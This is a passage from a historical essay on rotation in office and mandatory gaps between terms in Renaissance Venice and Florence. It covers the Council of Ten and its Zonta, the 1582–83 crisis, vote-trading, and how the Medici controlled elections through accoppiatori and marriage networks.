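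His cousin, another Cosimo, had his name drawn for prior in 1459, when he was about three, and for the Twelve the following year, after he had died. The elder Cosimo died in 1464, but his name was drawn for the Sixteen in 1465 and six more times by 1480 for the Bankers' Guild, which chose its consuls by similar draws. By contrast, the name of the political writer Niccolò Machiavelli was never drawn for the Tre Maggiori.

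The distinction mattered most after the Medici fell in 1494. Florence then set up a large ruling council, the Consiglio Maggiore, and admitted men who had been drawn for the Tre Maggiori or whose immediate family had been. More than 3,000 qualified. A man whom officials had rejected as too young when he was a boy could therefore have gained a seat for himself and his sons, on grounds similar to those that admitted Venetian patricians to their own council.

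## Did the gap stop a small group from running Venice?

A fairly small group ran Venice even though the gap kept Venetians from holding the same office year after year. The clearest evidence comes from the late sixteenth century. Lowry (1971), in *The Church and Venetian Political Change in the Later Cinquecento*, used the election registers to list the members of the Council of Ten and the leading Savi, the ministers who prepared the Senate's business.

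Earlier periods are harder to test. *The Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524* (Kohl, Mozzato and O'Connell 2009) puts some 70,000 records into a database, but the main registers behind it don't cover 1387 to 1437. Some registers give the date a man was elected, and others give the date he took up the post. Men who were elected also didn't always serve. In Verona, for example, the registers name nine governors for 1440, and apparently none of them ever held the post (O'Connell 2009, *Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524/Governanti di Venezia, 1332-1524*). A man who won two elections in a row might therefore look like a rule-breaker when he had in fact refused the first job.

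### Did the Ten obey the rule?

On the whole, the gap did stop a small group from running Venice. None of the ten men who took office in October 1578 was among the ten of October 1579, and none of the 1579 group was among the ten of October 1580. Zuanne Donato served almost as often as the law allowed, in 1573, 1576, 1578 and 1581. He returned in 1578 after only one year out, so the two-year gap that Da Mosto records was presumably a later change. Some men who joined mid-year appear to be exceptions, although Da Mosto says the gap applied to them too. For example, Lowry's lists put Antonio Bragadin on the Ten in 1575, 1576 and 1577, the second time as a mid-year replacement.

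Andrea Morosini, who wrote an official history of the republic, recorded a charge that before 1582 the Ten had let men take posts when they were too young or before their gap had ended. Lowry cites the passage but identifies no cases.

### Moving sideways

A powerful man rarely needed to cheat. He could move to another office of similar weight and come back when his gap ended.

Paolo Tiepolo, a former ambassador to France, Spain and Rome, kept returning to the same office despite the gap. In September 1576 he became one of the six Savi of the Council. The term was six months. According to Lowry, the gap was also six months, though Da Mosto's guide omits it. Tiepolo left in March 1577 and returned that September, and he did the same every year through 1582. Between September 1576 and March 1583 he was a Savio for 42 months out of 78, the most the law allowed.

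He was also named to the Zonta of the Ten every October from 1577 to 1581. He isn't listed in Lowry's notes on early departures from the Zonta for the first two of those years, so he seems to have kept his seat during his terms as a Savio and used it between them. He was probably in the inner circle throughout those five years.

He could do this because the Zonta apparently had no gap. Da Mosto says it had a one-year gap, but Lowry thinks this is a mistake, since reformers were still trying to introduce one in 1582. Tiepolo's five years in a row support Lowry. The lists show a few Zonta members disqualified for a time on technical grounds that Lowry doesn't explain, so there was some restriction, but it can't have been a compulsory year out.

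Others used the Zonta in the same way. Alessandro Gritti sat in it for most of the 1570s, with a short spell in the Ten itself, and was also a Savio of the Council nine or ten times that decade. Bragadin alternated between the Ten and the Zonta from 1571 to 1573.

Under a one-year gap, the Ten alone needed at least 20 men. But if men waiting out their gap could sit in the Zonta, 25 men could have filled all 25 seats in the two bodies indefinitely. Each October the ten outgoing members would have moved to the Zonta, and ten of its 15 members would have replaced them. A one-year gap for the Zonta as well would only have raised the minimum to 30, so long as men could still swap between the two.

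Brothers could also take turns in office, since the Venetian gap did not apply to an official's relatives. Jacomo and Zuanne Soranzo lived together in the family palace and were both well-known diplomats. When Jacomo gave up his place in the Zonta to take a military command on the mainland, Zuanne joined it at the next election. Jacomo returned in 1579, and Zuanne joined the Ten in 1580.

### How concentrated were the top offices?

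Lowry's figures cover the decade before the political crisis of 1582 and the decade after it.

| Offices | Places filled | Men who filled them | Share of the most frequent holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and Zonta, 1572–81 | About 350 | More than 120 | 28 men took at least half |
| Savi of the Council, 1582–92 | 167 | 46 | 13 men took 91 places |

Between forty and fifty men served on the Ten and the Zonta in a normal year. That was more than the number of seats, because men kept leaving for embassies and other posts and were replaced during the year.

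These numbers are well above what the gap required. Filling the six Savi posts, with six-month terms and six-month gaps, took only twelve men, but Venice used 46. The wider spread must have had other causes, such as the voters' preferences and the need to send experienced men abroad. The thirteen most frequent Savi could have filled every place themselves without breaking the rule.

Lowry also cites the historian James C. Davis's estimate that it took about a hundred nobles to keep all the important posts filled, including some forty who were waiting out a gap. For comparison, 1,439 nobles voted in the Great Council on one day in December 1582.

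Power was concentrated in individuals more than in clans. No two of the 28 men who dominated the Ten and the Zonta shared a surname, nor did any two of the thirteen leading Savi. The limit of one member per family on the Ten probably contributed to this variety. However, surnames don't show alliances by marriage. Marcantonio Barbaro's son married Jacomo Foscarini's daughter in 1573, and the two fathers, both among the thirteen Savi, shared a palace and invested together in a large land scheme.

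### The crisis of 1582–83

By the 1570s the Ten and the Zonta not only protected the state from plots but also ran the mint, chose the officials in charge of grain and salt, and handled secret diplomacy. In 1572, only months after the naval victory at Lepanto, they opened the contacts with the Ottomans that led to a separate peace and the loss of Cyprus.

The Zonta was the weak point because the Ten drew up its own list of fifteen names, which the Great Council could only accept or reject. The Council had already made difficulties roughly ten times that century when it rejected Andrea da Leze, a procurator of St Mark, in 1581. The Ten got him in anyway by raising the number of procurators who could attend by right from three to four.

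On Ascension Day in 1582, some young nobles fought with a group of hired toughs on the Lido. The toughs complained to the Ten first, and when relatives of three wounded nobles came to file their own complaint, the Ten sent them away. Zuanne Donato, one of the Heads of the Ten, reportedly said "Sumus tot reges", roughly "we are so many kings". People talked about it all summer.

On 1 October the Great Council rejected three of the fifteen names for the new Zonta. The Ten offered concessions, including a ban on procurators, but the Great Council refused these and would not accept a single name. Nobles hurried to leave the Ten for other posts, and the Ten met three times in two months. Three of the best-known men on the rejected list, including Tiepolo, became Savi of the Council that autumn.

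Tiepolo argued in the Senate that the government now had no proper secret council, and that ten men without a Zonta would be a real oligarchy. His argument was self-interested but had some merit, because the Zonta did bring more people into secret business.

In December the doge and his councillors proposed a compromise. The Ten would keep the mint and the most secret intelligence, the Senate would control spending, and members of the Zonta would have to observe a gap, as members of the Ten did. After days of argument the security clauses passed narrowly, by 764 votes to 582, with 78 undecided. The gap for the Zonta passed by a much wider margin, 934 to 338, with 92 undecided.

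It never took effect. When the Ten put forward a new list in January, the Great Council accepted one of the fifteen men on it. More proposals failed in the spring, and supporters of the Zonta stopped mentioning it. On 1 May the doge proposed a committee of twenty to help manage the mint. The committee looked rather like a Zonta under another name, and the proposal lost by 707 votes to 502. Two days later the mint went to the Senate.

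The nobles could therefore have kept the Zonta with a gap, but they chose to abolish the Zonta instead. Lowry thinks much of the opposition was to the people nominated more than to the institution. If so, a gap would not have satisfied the opponents, since the same men could have come back after a year.

### Did power change hands?

Several historians have treated 1582 as a turning point. William Bouwsma saw a conservative faction giving way to new men, and Aldo Stella described one ruling group replacing another. Gaetano Cozzi linked the reform to the *giovani*, or "young men", who were supposedly less friendly to the papacy than the old guard. The pope's ambassador in Venice similarly complained at the time that he now had to conduct delicate business through a crowd of inexperienced senators.

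Lowry checked who held office after the reform. Of the 28 men who had dominated the Ten and the Zonta, eight became Savi of the Council in the next decade and three more sat in the reduced Ten. Nine had died before the reform or within months of it, one had become doge, and one had lost his office for misusing public money. That leaves only six who might have been pushed aside. All thirteen leading Savi after the reform had sat in the Ten or the Zonta before it.

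The route to power had changed. With the Ten weakened, the Savi became the most powerful ministers in Venice. They sat in the Collegio, the steering committee that prepared the Senate's business. Only a member of the Collegio could put a motion to the Senate, and ordinary senators had to wait until the Savi had finished speaking. One seventeenth-century observer remarked that the Senate saw only what the Collegio chose to show it. The Senate rarely rejected the Collegio's proposals.

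The short gap required between terms as a Savio of the Council did little to keep a determined man out of the office. Jacomo Foscarini held it at some point in every year from 1580 until he died in 1602. From 1595 to 1601, he served from June to December each year and then waited until the following June.

Lowry even suggests that the reform narrowed the ruling group. The Zonta had provided about thirty extra places a year, counting replacements. Once these were gone, more men were competing for fewer posts.

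I think his lists settle who held office, at least for the first ten years. They can't show how the Senate voted, and the other historians have a point there. Lowry accepts that the old system, in which a few men worked through two councils and could use one to bypass the other, ended in 1583. The ambassador in Rome had sometimes written to the Ten twice a week, but afterwards there are years with only two or three letters. The Senate's more than 200 members now heard business that the Ten had kept to itself, even if the same ministers presented it.

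The Ten came under attack again in 1628. Renier Zeno, a noble who had served as one of its Heads, accused the doge, Giovanni Corner, of letting his sons take honours and church income that the law denied them. One of the sons led an armed attack on Zeno and wounded him. When the Ten later banished Zeno for his continued criticism, members of the Great Council protested loudly, and the council ordered a review of the Ten's powers. The Ten kept most of those powers.

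The contumacia was no help in a dispute of this kind because it did not apply to the doge, his sons or church posts. Lowry notes that other Corners had drawn on church wealth in much the same way in the 1560s. One of them had a cousin who was a cardinal and bishop of Padua, and two sons who became abbots of the same rich monastery in Verona, one after the other.

### Vote-trading

Venetians called canvassing and the trading of votes *broglio*, after the patch of ground by the ducal palace where nobles gathered before elections. According to an anonymous eighteenth-century writer who clearly had inside knowledge of the practice, a candidate's closest relatives and friends met and sorted the voters one by one into supporters, opponents and the undecided. They then lobbied the undecided and asked everyone they won over to lobby others.

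Much of this was ordinary electioneering. In 1570 Paolo Paruta, later a well-known writer and statesman, thanked a count from Verona for some asparagus and promised him the support of his own friends and relatives for a local post. But anyone who received a favour in one election was expected to return it in the next. Groups swapped votes, and some swore an oath to keep the bargain.

Others tampered with the election itself. In the Great Council, nobles drew balls from an urn, and those who drew gold ones joined the committees that nominated candidates. In 1579 three nobles were accused of bribing the boys who helped with the ballots to slip them gold balls. The Ten pursued only one of them. In a Senate election in 1586, Zuanne Soranzo and a rival tied, and in the second vote both men received more votes than there were voters in the room. Officials declared Soranzo the winner by fourteen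 votes. At the next meeting, someone read out all the laws against broglio.

The Council of Ten banned canvassing in 1483, and in 1517 the Venetians created special magistrates, the Censors, to stop it. A law of 1588 raised the penalty to 500 ducats and ten years' exile, and the patriarch of Venice released nobles from any oaths they had sworn about their votes. Yet Lowry found no case against a noble in the Censors' records for 1570 to 1600. The Censors prosecuted ballot boys, and ordinary citizens who bet on the results.

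Frequent elections probably encouraged broglio. The noble diarist Francesco da Molin explained that one man was up for election today and another tomorrow, so each could return the other's favor. Short terms also discouraged enforcement, because a Censor who prosecuted his fellow nobles would need their votes in a few months.

The gap may have made such bargains easier still. Two men who wanted the same seat were rivals, but while one of them was in contumacia he could support the other without hurting his own chances, and expect the favour back when their positions were reversed. Tiepolo and the Soranzo brothers may have had some kind of arrangement. Six times between 1577 and 1584, Tiepolo became a Savio in the same election as one of the brothers, often with a similar vote. In 1579 he had 181 votes in favour and Jacomo had 187, and in 1582 they had 209 and 203. But Lowry looked for a marriage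 or business tie between the families and found none, and two popular candidates might get similar votes anyway.

The problem seems to have got worse in the late sixteenth century. The Venetians passed nine measures on electoral practices between 1578 and 1596, many more than in the previous 25 years. Lowry's explanations are the loss of the Zonta's places and perhaps a decline in trade that made paid offices more attractive. These are more convincing than frequent elections, which don't explain the change because terms had been short for centuries.

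### Why did nobody take over?

Still, no family turned Venice into a lordship before the republic fell in 1797, and the gap may be part of the reason. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the Ten, which had a gap, and the Zonta, which did the same work in the same room but apparently had none. Even Bragadin was elected to the Ten only five times in the ten years to 1581, while Gritti and Tiepolo stayed in the Zonta almost as long as they liked. The comparison is imperfect because the Ten also nominated the Zonta and could keep choosing its friends.

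Regular vacancies also gave ambitious men a reason to be patient. Paruta stood for Savio of the Mainland and lost in December 1581 and again six months later, then won in November 1582. In *It's a Doges' Life*, Merelo makes a similar argument about the doges, who reigned for an average of 10.9 years before 1329 and 6.8 years afterwards. Merelo suggests that electors chose old men so that the post would soon be vacant again, and that powerful families preferred waiting for the next election to risking a coup. The argument relies on only about two dozen families being eligible, which seems far too few, as Kohl and colleagues have more than a hundred in their database. It could still hold if only a few of those families had a serious chance of producing a doge.

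Other safeguards look more important to me. Venice gave almost no one the power to act alone. The doge needed his councillors, the Savi needed the Senate, and the Ten voted on everything. Secret ballots let an obscure noble vote against a powerful one without suffering for it, and in 1582 the Great Council ended the Zonta by refusing to approve its proposed members. None of the doges or procurators made himself lord of the city, although they held office for life.

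The closed patriciate probably mattered too. A lord would have taken away what every other noble family had inherited, so those families all had a reason to stop him. Shared commercial interests are a weaker explanation, at least by this period. When Spain offered Venice a monopoly of the spice trade at Lisbon in 1585, Foscarini and Bragadin wanted to accept, but Venice refused, possibly in part because of the Morosini family's business in the eastern Mediterranean.

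The gap did make it harder for a leading man to protect himself from the Ten. In 1584 the Ten arrested Jacomo Soranzo for dealing with foreign princes, leaking secrets and scheming to become a cardinal. He had been a Savio of the Council nine times in the ten years before the reform, but the Zonta was gone and neither he nor his brother was on the Ten that year. Fourteen of the fifteen votes were for lifelong exile. A little over two years later, a Ten with different members pardoned him and let him return.

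## How did the Medici rule a city whose government changed every two months?

From 1434 to 1494 the Medici ruled Florence by controlling whose names could be drawn for office. They seldom held those offices themselves. The Signoria still changed every two months, and officials still enforced the divieto by turning away men who had served too recently, but much of the power lay with people and bodies to which the divieto did not apply. The standard account is Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966), which follows the family's electoral controls through the period's crises and reforms.

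### Two draws, a year apart

Short terms nearly ruined the Medici before they came to power. In September 1433 a Signoria hostile to Cosimo de' Medici took office. Its Standard-bearer, Bernardo Guadagni, was a friend of the Albizzi, the leading family of the ruling oligarchy. Guadagni had owed taxes, which would have barred him from the post, but Rinaldo degli Albizzi reportedly paid the debt for him. According to the reference site WEHD, Cosimo was called to the palace and imprisoned in its tower. An assembly of citizens then approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with full powers, and Cosimo went into exile.

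The Signoria that took office on 1 September 1434 favoured Cosimo. It called its own assembly, and the resulting balìa met on 28 September, recalled him the next day and exiled Rinaldo with some of his followers. Only five governments had served between the one that banished Cosimo and the one that brought him back.

Brown University notes that the registers omit the Signorie chosen in October 1433 and October 1434, and have a Latin note that the priorate is missing. This may mean that each regime, having just won, appointed the next government because it didn't trust the draw.

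### The men who filled the bags

The accoppiatori were the officials who put the approved names into the bags after a scrutiny, and their work normally ended there. The balìa of 1434 kept them in post and let them choose, before each election, the few names from which the notary would draw the next Signoria. Florentines called this an election *a mano*, "by hand". The notary still drew slips from a bag, but the bag held only the names of people the accoppiatori were willing to see in office.

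Florentines preselected candidates before the Medici came to power. According to Brown University, they used accoppiatori to do this on some occasions in the 1340s. From about 1387 the oligarchs also had a *borsellino*, a small purse holding the names of men they considered loyal, which supplied three of the six priors from the major guilds.

Three guaranteed seats helped the regime because the Signoria needed six votes out of nine to act. Suppose that 40% of the men in the ordinary bags supported the regime. If the notary drew all nine names from those bags, the regime would get six votes about 10% of the time. If the borsellino guaranteed it three seats, it would need only three of the other six, and would get them about 46% of the time. If the accoppiatori chose all nine men by hand, the regime could be sure of its votes, provided they judged the men correctly.

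Many citizens disliked the practice, and the Medici could not keep it going without a break. Ordinary draws returned from 1455 to 1458, and again for about a year from 1465, the year after Cosimo died. Both times a new balìa restored hand-picked elections.

From 1471 the accoppiatori changed every year, but the outgoing ones helped the Signoria choose their replacements, so the group could perpetuate itself.

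### Commissions and standing councils

Florence had long used a commission called a balìa in emergencies. Its members included the men then in the Tre Maggiori and many others chosen for the occasion. A balìa could change the electoral law and order a new scrutiny without going through the ordinary legislative councils, which often resisted the Medici. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination*, a 2023 article on Cosimo and the balìa, attributes the Medici's long dominance to these commissions and to their control of the electoral lists.

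Only a Signoria could summon the citizens to approve a balìa, a commission that could in turn renew the powers of the accoppiatori, who chose the Signoria. Florence had eight balìe between 1434 and 1480, some of which sat for several years.

The balìa of 1458 shows how Cosimo used other people's terms of office. An earlier Standard-bearer had wanted to call one without Cosimo's consent, and Cosimo's supporters in the Signoria mocked him so harshly that he broke down and left office. Once Cosimo was ready, he let Luca Pitti, the Standard-bearer that summer, force the measure through with threats, and Pitti would have taken the blame if it had gone badly.

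That same year the regime set up the Council of the Hundred, a permanent body that considered elections, taxes and the hiring of soldiers before the older councils did. The matters most important to the Medici therefore went first to a council that was friendlier to them.

The Council of Seventy went much further. Lorenzo de' Medici, Cosimo's grandson, created it through a balìa in 1480, two years after conspirators led by the Pazzi family killed his brother and wounded him. The council took over choosing the Signoria and assumed some of its powers, including much of its control over foreign policy and finance, which the council exercised through committees of its own members. Members, including Lorenzo, served for five years, and the regime renewed the council until 1494.

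### Did the divieto still apply?

The men who held the main posts behind Medici rule avoided the mandatory gap between offices because their terms were extended or renewed. The gap began only when a term ended, so it did not affect an accoppiatore whose powers were extended. The Seventy likewise continued from one five-year term to the next. Harrington would have called this prolongation of magistracy.

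A member of the Seventy could help govern Florence continuously for 14 years. More than eighty Signorie held office in that time, and under the three-year gap that Leonardo Bruni reported, no one could have served as a prior for more than about 5% of it.

The bar on returning to the Signoria seems to have stayed in force. Brown University's historians mention no suspension or shortening of it, and the draws suggest that the people choosing the names had to work around it. Officials rejected fewer men before filling a seat when they drew from the borsellino than when they drew from the general purse. The historians point out that nobody would bother to preselect a man who was going to be ineligible. The people choosing the names would not have had to consider this if the regime had lifted the bar.

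A balìa could exempt particular people from the rule, and may sometimes have done so. But the Medici had little reason to attack the rule openly, because it was popular and mostly constrained other people. The accoppiatori also chose names just before each draw, so they could skip anyone who was still barred.

### Cosimo's six months

Cosimo dominated Florence for almost thirty years but was Standard-bearer of Justice for only six months of that time. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, count three two-month terms, which began in January 1435, January 1439 and September 1445. These terms made up less than 2% of the period between his return and his death in August 1464.

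The divieto would have allowed Cosimo more terms as Standard-bearer than he served. The office rotated among the four quarters of the city, so his quarter, San Giovanni, held it once every eight months. With a three-year gap required between terms, a man from San Giovanni could serve once every forty months. Cosimo could have served nine terms, or 18 months in total, but he served three, or six months.

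Cosimo's son Piero was Standard-bearer once, in 1461. Lorenzo never held the post, and neither did his son, also named Piero, whom the Florentines expelled in 1494. The four successive heads of the family held the city's highest post for a total of eight months in sixty years.

For much of that time, the age rules alone would have barred the head of the family from the highest offices. Lorenzo was twenty when his father died in 1469. He was ten years too young to be a prior and, by Brown University's figure for the age limit, twenty years too young to be Standard-bearer. Leading citizens still accepted him as the head of the regime.

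Cosimo held a few other posts, including a year as a bank official in 1428 and some military and public-debt commissions. He almost never made speeches, although clerks recorded the city's political debates in great detail. Padgett and Ansell know of two exceptions after he took power, one of them in a 1446 debate about electoral reform.

Foreign rulers nevertheless went to Cosimo's house to settle their business with Florence, which annoyed the officials they bypassed. Having no office could also be convenient. In *The House of Medici*, Grossi quotes a letter in which Cosimo answered a request from the pope by explaining how little a private citizen could do in a free state.

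### Marriage, business and the Medici party

Padgett and Ansell wanted to know how one family had acquired this position. They took most of their evidence from a history of the Medici party by Dale Kent, which draws on letters, tax returns and lists of exiles. From it they coded nine kinds of tie between families:

- marriage
- trade, business partnership, employment in a bank, and shared or rented property
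- patronage and personal loans
- friendship, and standing surety for someone in exile

They counted everyone with the same surname as one family. By this definition, the political elite had 215 families, and Kent recorded at least one marriage or economic tie for 92 of them.

The Medici's supporters were about as wealthy as their opponents. In 1427, median wealth per family was 20,874 florins among the supporters and 21,053 among the opponents. The opponents did include fewer new families, but the Medici's supporters still came from older families than the neutrals did. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, which contemporaries on both sides believed, that the Medici led new and rising families against an old and wealthy oligarchy.

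The two sides differed much more in how their members were connected. Padgett and Ansell used only marriage and economic links to group families that had similar ties to outsiders. One set of families could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93% of that set joined the Medici party. Of the remaining families that took a side, 82% joined the oligarchs.

Families in the Medici party were connected through the Medici and had very few links to one another. The typical family that married into the Medici had marriage ties to only two other families in the network. For families that married into two comparable groups of leading oligarchs, the figures were 4.5 and 6.5. Padgett and Ansell also measured how far each network depended on a few go-betweens, on a scale from zero, where all families are equally important as go-betweens, to one, where every connection runs through a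 single family. Marriage ties scored 0.36 among the Medici's supporters and 0.18 among the oligarchs, while economic ties scored 0.43 and 0.20.

The Medici also kept different kinds of supporters apart. They married mostly into old families from other parts of the city, with only 14% of their marriages inside their own quarter, San Giovanni. They did business with newer families, and 59% of their economic ties were inside the quarter. The old families looked down on the new ones and rarely met them, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against the Medici.

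The difference showed in September 1434, just before Cosimo's recall. (Padgett and Ansell give the year as 1433, which must be a slip because they place Cosimo in exile at the time.) Rinaldo degli Albizzi told his allies to bring armed men to a square so that they could seize the palace. Only some came, and they talked, had doubts and began to drift away while Rinaldo tried to fetch more. The oligarchs had many ties among themselves, but several of their families had a claim to lead. The Medici's supporters quickly gathered at the palace to defend the Signoria, even though Cosimo was in Venice.

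### Why the man in the middle didn't need a seat

A prior held authority for two months, but a marriage or business partnership could last for decades. Someone who wanted a tax reduction, a good match for his daughter or a place in the electoral bags had reason to approach Cosimo, whoever the priors were that month. If he later became a prior, he knew that Cosimo had helped him and that he would need Cosimo's help again when his term ended.

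Cosimo rarely had to give orders. Padgett and Ansell describe visitors who pleaded with him and came away with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". They had to guess what he wanted and try to provide it. When Neri Capponi, another leading politician, asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo told him to learn his language.

Padgett and Ansell call this style "robust action". By committing himself to as little as possible, Cosimo kept his options open while other people revealed their plans. It also helped him judge disputes while leading one side. A Standard-bearer who pushed through a law for his friends visibly took their side, but Cosimo could say he had only passed on a request.

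They think the network grew out of the oligarchs' own choices after 1378, not from a plan of his. That year, wool workers known as the Ciompi rose up and briefly took over the government. The old families regained control in 1382 and afterwards shunned those that had cooperated with the guild regime. Of 15 prominent families whose members had served in that regime's Signorie, six clearly supported the Medici in 1434 and only three supported the oligarchs. The shunned families had few others to marry into, and the Medici were willing to marry them.

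The network evidence is strong on how Cosimo won in 1434, but much weaker on how his family kept power for the next sixty years. The data end in 1434, and Kent's book has more on families that took sides than on neutral ones. Later, 12 of the 14 elite marriages that Lorenzo's personal secretary registered joined families from different quarters, compared with 11 of 19 other elite marriages. Lorenzo witnessed several of these matches and occasionally paid the dowry. This fits the idea that the family was still managing its supporters' connections, although the numbers are tiny.

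Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo's followers were too isolated and suspicious of one another to organize a revolt. But after his death, several of the regime's most senior men, including Luca Pitti, joined forces against his son Piero. They backed the return to ordinary draws in 1465 and tried to remove Piero the following year. They failed, and Piero's side brought back elections by hand. So the Medici still needed to control the bags even with their personal network, at least under an heir with less authority than Cosimo.

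### Did the bar on relatives help the Medici?

Before 1434 the divieto was probably a nuisance to the Medici, as it was to every large family. Once they controlled the bags, I think it helped them more than it hurt.

The limits on holding office hindered the Medici less than their ambitious allies, because the family wanted so few seats for itself. A man like Pitti could be Standard-bearer for two months, but then had to wait a long time to serve again, and his brothers and cousins could not immediately take over from him. Because relatives could not serve together, he also sat with men from eight other families. If those men had few ties to each other and all depended on the Medici, they were unlikely to form a rival group in eight weeks.

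The rule did make the regime harder to run. The Medici needed reliable men to make up most of the 171 or more in rotation for the Signoria, and these men had to come from the right quarters of the city. Every eight months, each quarter supplied one Standard-bearer, six priors from the major guilds and two from the minor guilds. If one man's service barred his relatives for six months, as Bruni reported, the Standard-bearer and the six major-guild priors had to come from seven different families.

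Padgett and Ansell's counts suggest that the Medici would have struggled to fill the Signoria from their own party. They list 21 Medici families in San Giovanni, but only eight in Santo Spirito, seven in Santa Maria Novella and six in Santa Croce. Even if every family always had an eligible man, the Medici could not have filled Santa Croce's share of the seats. They had no families to spare in Santa Maria Novella, and they needed the same families for the Twelve and the Sixteen. The regime must have relied on some of the 126 neutral families, or on people of lower standing.

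The limits on reappointment probably made the Medici regime broader and more cautious than one that could reappoint thirty favourites. They may also explain why the Medici cared so much about choosing names shortly before each draw. A name could stay in an ordinary bag for years, and in that time the man could change his mind about the regime.

Under the divieto, a cousin's term as prior made a man ineligible for office for six months, but under the Medici, a father's opposition to Cosimo could exclude him for life. Ricciardelli (2015), in *La represión del disenso en Florencia en la época de Cósimo*, describes how the Otto di Guardia, the magistrates responsible for state security, listed opponents under Cosimo. Their political disgrace lasted for life and passed down the male line.

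### Many office-holders, few rulers

Many people held office in Florence both before and during Medici rule. The three leading bodies had about 9,000 turns in office to fill over the sixty years the Medici ruled.

New families had often reached the top. Padgett and Ansell record when each family in the elite of the early 1430s first had a member in the priorate, which Florentines treated as a measure of a family's standing:

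| First prior | Oligarch families | Medici families | Neutral families | All families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1282–1299 | 24 | 19 | 26 | 72 |
| 1300–1342 | 10 | 7 | 30 | 48 |
| 1343–1377 | 5 | 9 | 31 | 45 |
| 1378–1434 | 2 | 7 | 33 | 44 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The last column includes six families that were evenly split between the two parties. Most of the 21 magnate families are in the first row because of their age, although the law had kept them out of the priorate.

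Of the families with a known date, 43% had arrived since 1343 and 21% since 1378. Venice, by contrast, had a closed patriciate. Padgett (2010), in *Open Elite?*, attributes part of Florence's openness to the fact that families ranked differently by wealth, political office and age. A rich new family could marry into an old one that was short of money. Padgett finds that this kind of social mobility was greatest under the Albizzi, in the decades before Cosimo took over.

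Yet people already complained in those years that holding office did not mean holding power. Witt's *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* (1976) opens with a remark by the chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti about his time in the city's councils in the 1420s. He thought that many men were elected to office and few to the government.

The Medici let fewer new families into the priorate. According to Padgett and Ansell, the periodic waves of new families stopped permanently after 1434, even though Cosimo had a reputation as the new men's champion. A review of John Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575* in Reviews in History summarizes Rubinstein's similar view that the Medici regime was elitist and did not offer a popular alternative to the oligarchy it had replaced.

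But many men still had a claim to office. More than 3,000 qualified for the new ruling council of 1494. Brown University's estimates imply a population of around 70,000 at the time. If about a fifth of them were men over thirty, roughly one in five of those men belonged to the political class. Many probably came from families that had been eligible for generations.

The Medici could share out so many offices without sharing much power because each office conferred so little. A prior had one of nine votes for two months. He had not chosen his colleagues, and he had hardly learned the business before he left. The accoppiatori and the inner circle of advisers, and later the Seventy, were the ones who knew what had happened last year and what was planned for the next.

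Office was still well worth having, even for a merchant who decided nothing during his two months in the palace. Padgett and McLean (2011), in *Economic Credit in Renaissance Florence*, argue that election to the Signoria publicly certified a man's honour, which helped him obtain credit in business. Elections also brought carefully chosen newcomers into the elite's commercial networks. The Medici could therefore reward a merchant with a seat and lose little, since he would be gone before he could do much with it.

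After the Florentines expelled the Medici, the new council suspended the draw and, from May 1495, selected office-holders through electors who were not allowed to hold office themselves.

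## What did rotation cost in experience, and who gained from it?

Rotation could harm a republic in two ways. Officials might leave just as they were learning the work, and permanent staff might take real control because only they knew how to do it, a problem known as expertise capture. Long-serving clerks reduce the loss of knowledge but make capture more likely, because a secretary who stays for thirty years can both teach each new magistrate the job and influence his decisions.

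### The State Inquisitors

Venice faced both problems in the State Inquisitors, three magistrates it created within the Council of Ten in 1539 to find out who was leaking secrets. They later also took on spying, banditry and public order. *L'anima dei governi*, Lonardi's thesis on Venetian espionage in the later seventeenth century, uses election and cash registers to work out who served and for how long.

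An Inquisitor's term was one year, but he had to step down as soon as he left the Ten or the ducal council, usually for another post. Eleven men served in 1602–03, and only one lasted the whole year. Six to eight a year was more typical. In the year from October 1671, unusually, nobody needed replacing.

In October 1652 the Inquisitors noted that they had no book recording complaints and other important business. They saw that very serious matters could be forgotten when the Inquisitors changed, especially if their secretary changed at the same time. They started a register, and from 1661 the secretary had to read it whenever a new group of three took over.

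Venice's spies also worried about turnover among magistrates. In 1621 an informer named Francesco Zappata wanted a formal commitment before he would do any more work, complaining that magistrates kept changing and that one would not honour what another had promised. Giovanni Battista Brunacchi, who spied inside the imperial embassy in Venice, thanked the Inquisitors for his monthly pay in 1650 but wondered whether their successors would want to hear from him.

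Venice partly made up for the turnover by electing the same men again. Of the 43 Inquisitors of the 1670s, 25 served more than once in their careers. Fifteen men active between 1645 and 1699 served at least five times each, and Andrea Erizzo served twelve times between 1671 and 1709. An Inquisitor could come from the Ten or from the ducal councillors, so a man still in contumacia for one body might qualify through the other. Lonardi does not go as far as calling these men specialists, but thinks that in most decades a few of them gave the office some continuity.

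The same practice kept the office in a narrow circle. None of the families that joined the nobility in the seventeenth century supplied an Inquisitor. In 1677 Battista Nani, one of the most influential patricians, defended this kind of selectiveness in the Great Council. He argued that a weak senator did little harm because 263 other votes balanced his, whereas a weak member of the Ten had only sixteen colleagues. The argument is reasonable, but Nani was also protecting his own group's privileges against poorer nobles.

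### The secretaries who stayed

The men who kept Venetian government running from one term to the next came from the *cittadini originari*, a hereditary class of non-patrician citizens who could not vote in the councils but had privileged access to ducal chancery jobs. In the seventeenth century the chancery employed between eighty and a hundred of them, but they had been important long before then. Pozza (2025), in *The Venetian Chancellery from Tanto (1281) to Rafaino Caresini (1365)*, describes chancery officials who attended council meetings, assisted the main magistracies and travelled with embassies.

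Patricians depended on these men but did not entirely trust them. *Le tournant archivistique vu de Venise (XVe-XVIIe siècle)* finds that the rulers worried about the fragility of their archive and the reliability of its notaries. In the 1450s, according to Pozza (2023), the Council of Ten took control of appointing notaries to the most sensitive work, a right that had belonged to the doge and his councillors.

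A gap between offices could favour the staff, as access to Venice's secret archive shows. Da Mosto records a rule that closed the archive to all patricians except the Savi then in office. When a Savio's term ended, he lost the right to consult the papers he had been working from, while the grand chancellor, who ran the archive and served for life, kept his access. Venice did not put a senator above him until 1601.

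The Ten had four secretaries, and until the early seventeenth century they too served for life. They came to know the laws and the state's business better than many of the nobles in the Great Council. Venice responded by rotating the secretaries as well, and this became the settled practice in 1628, when the Senate took over their election.

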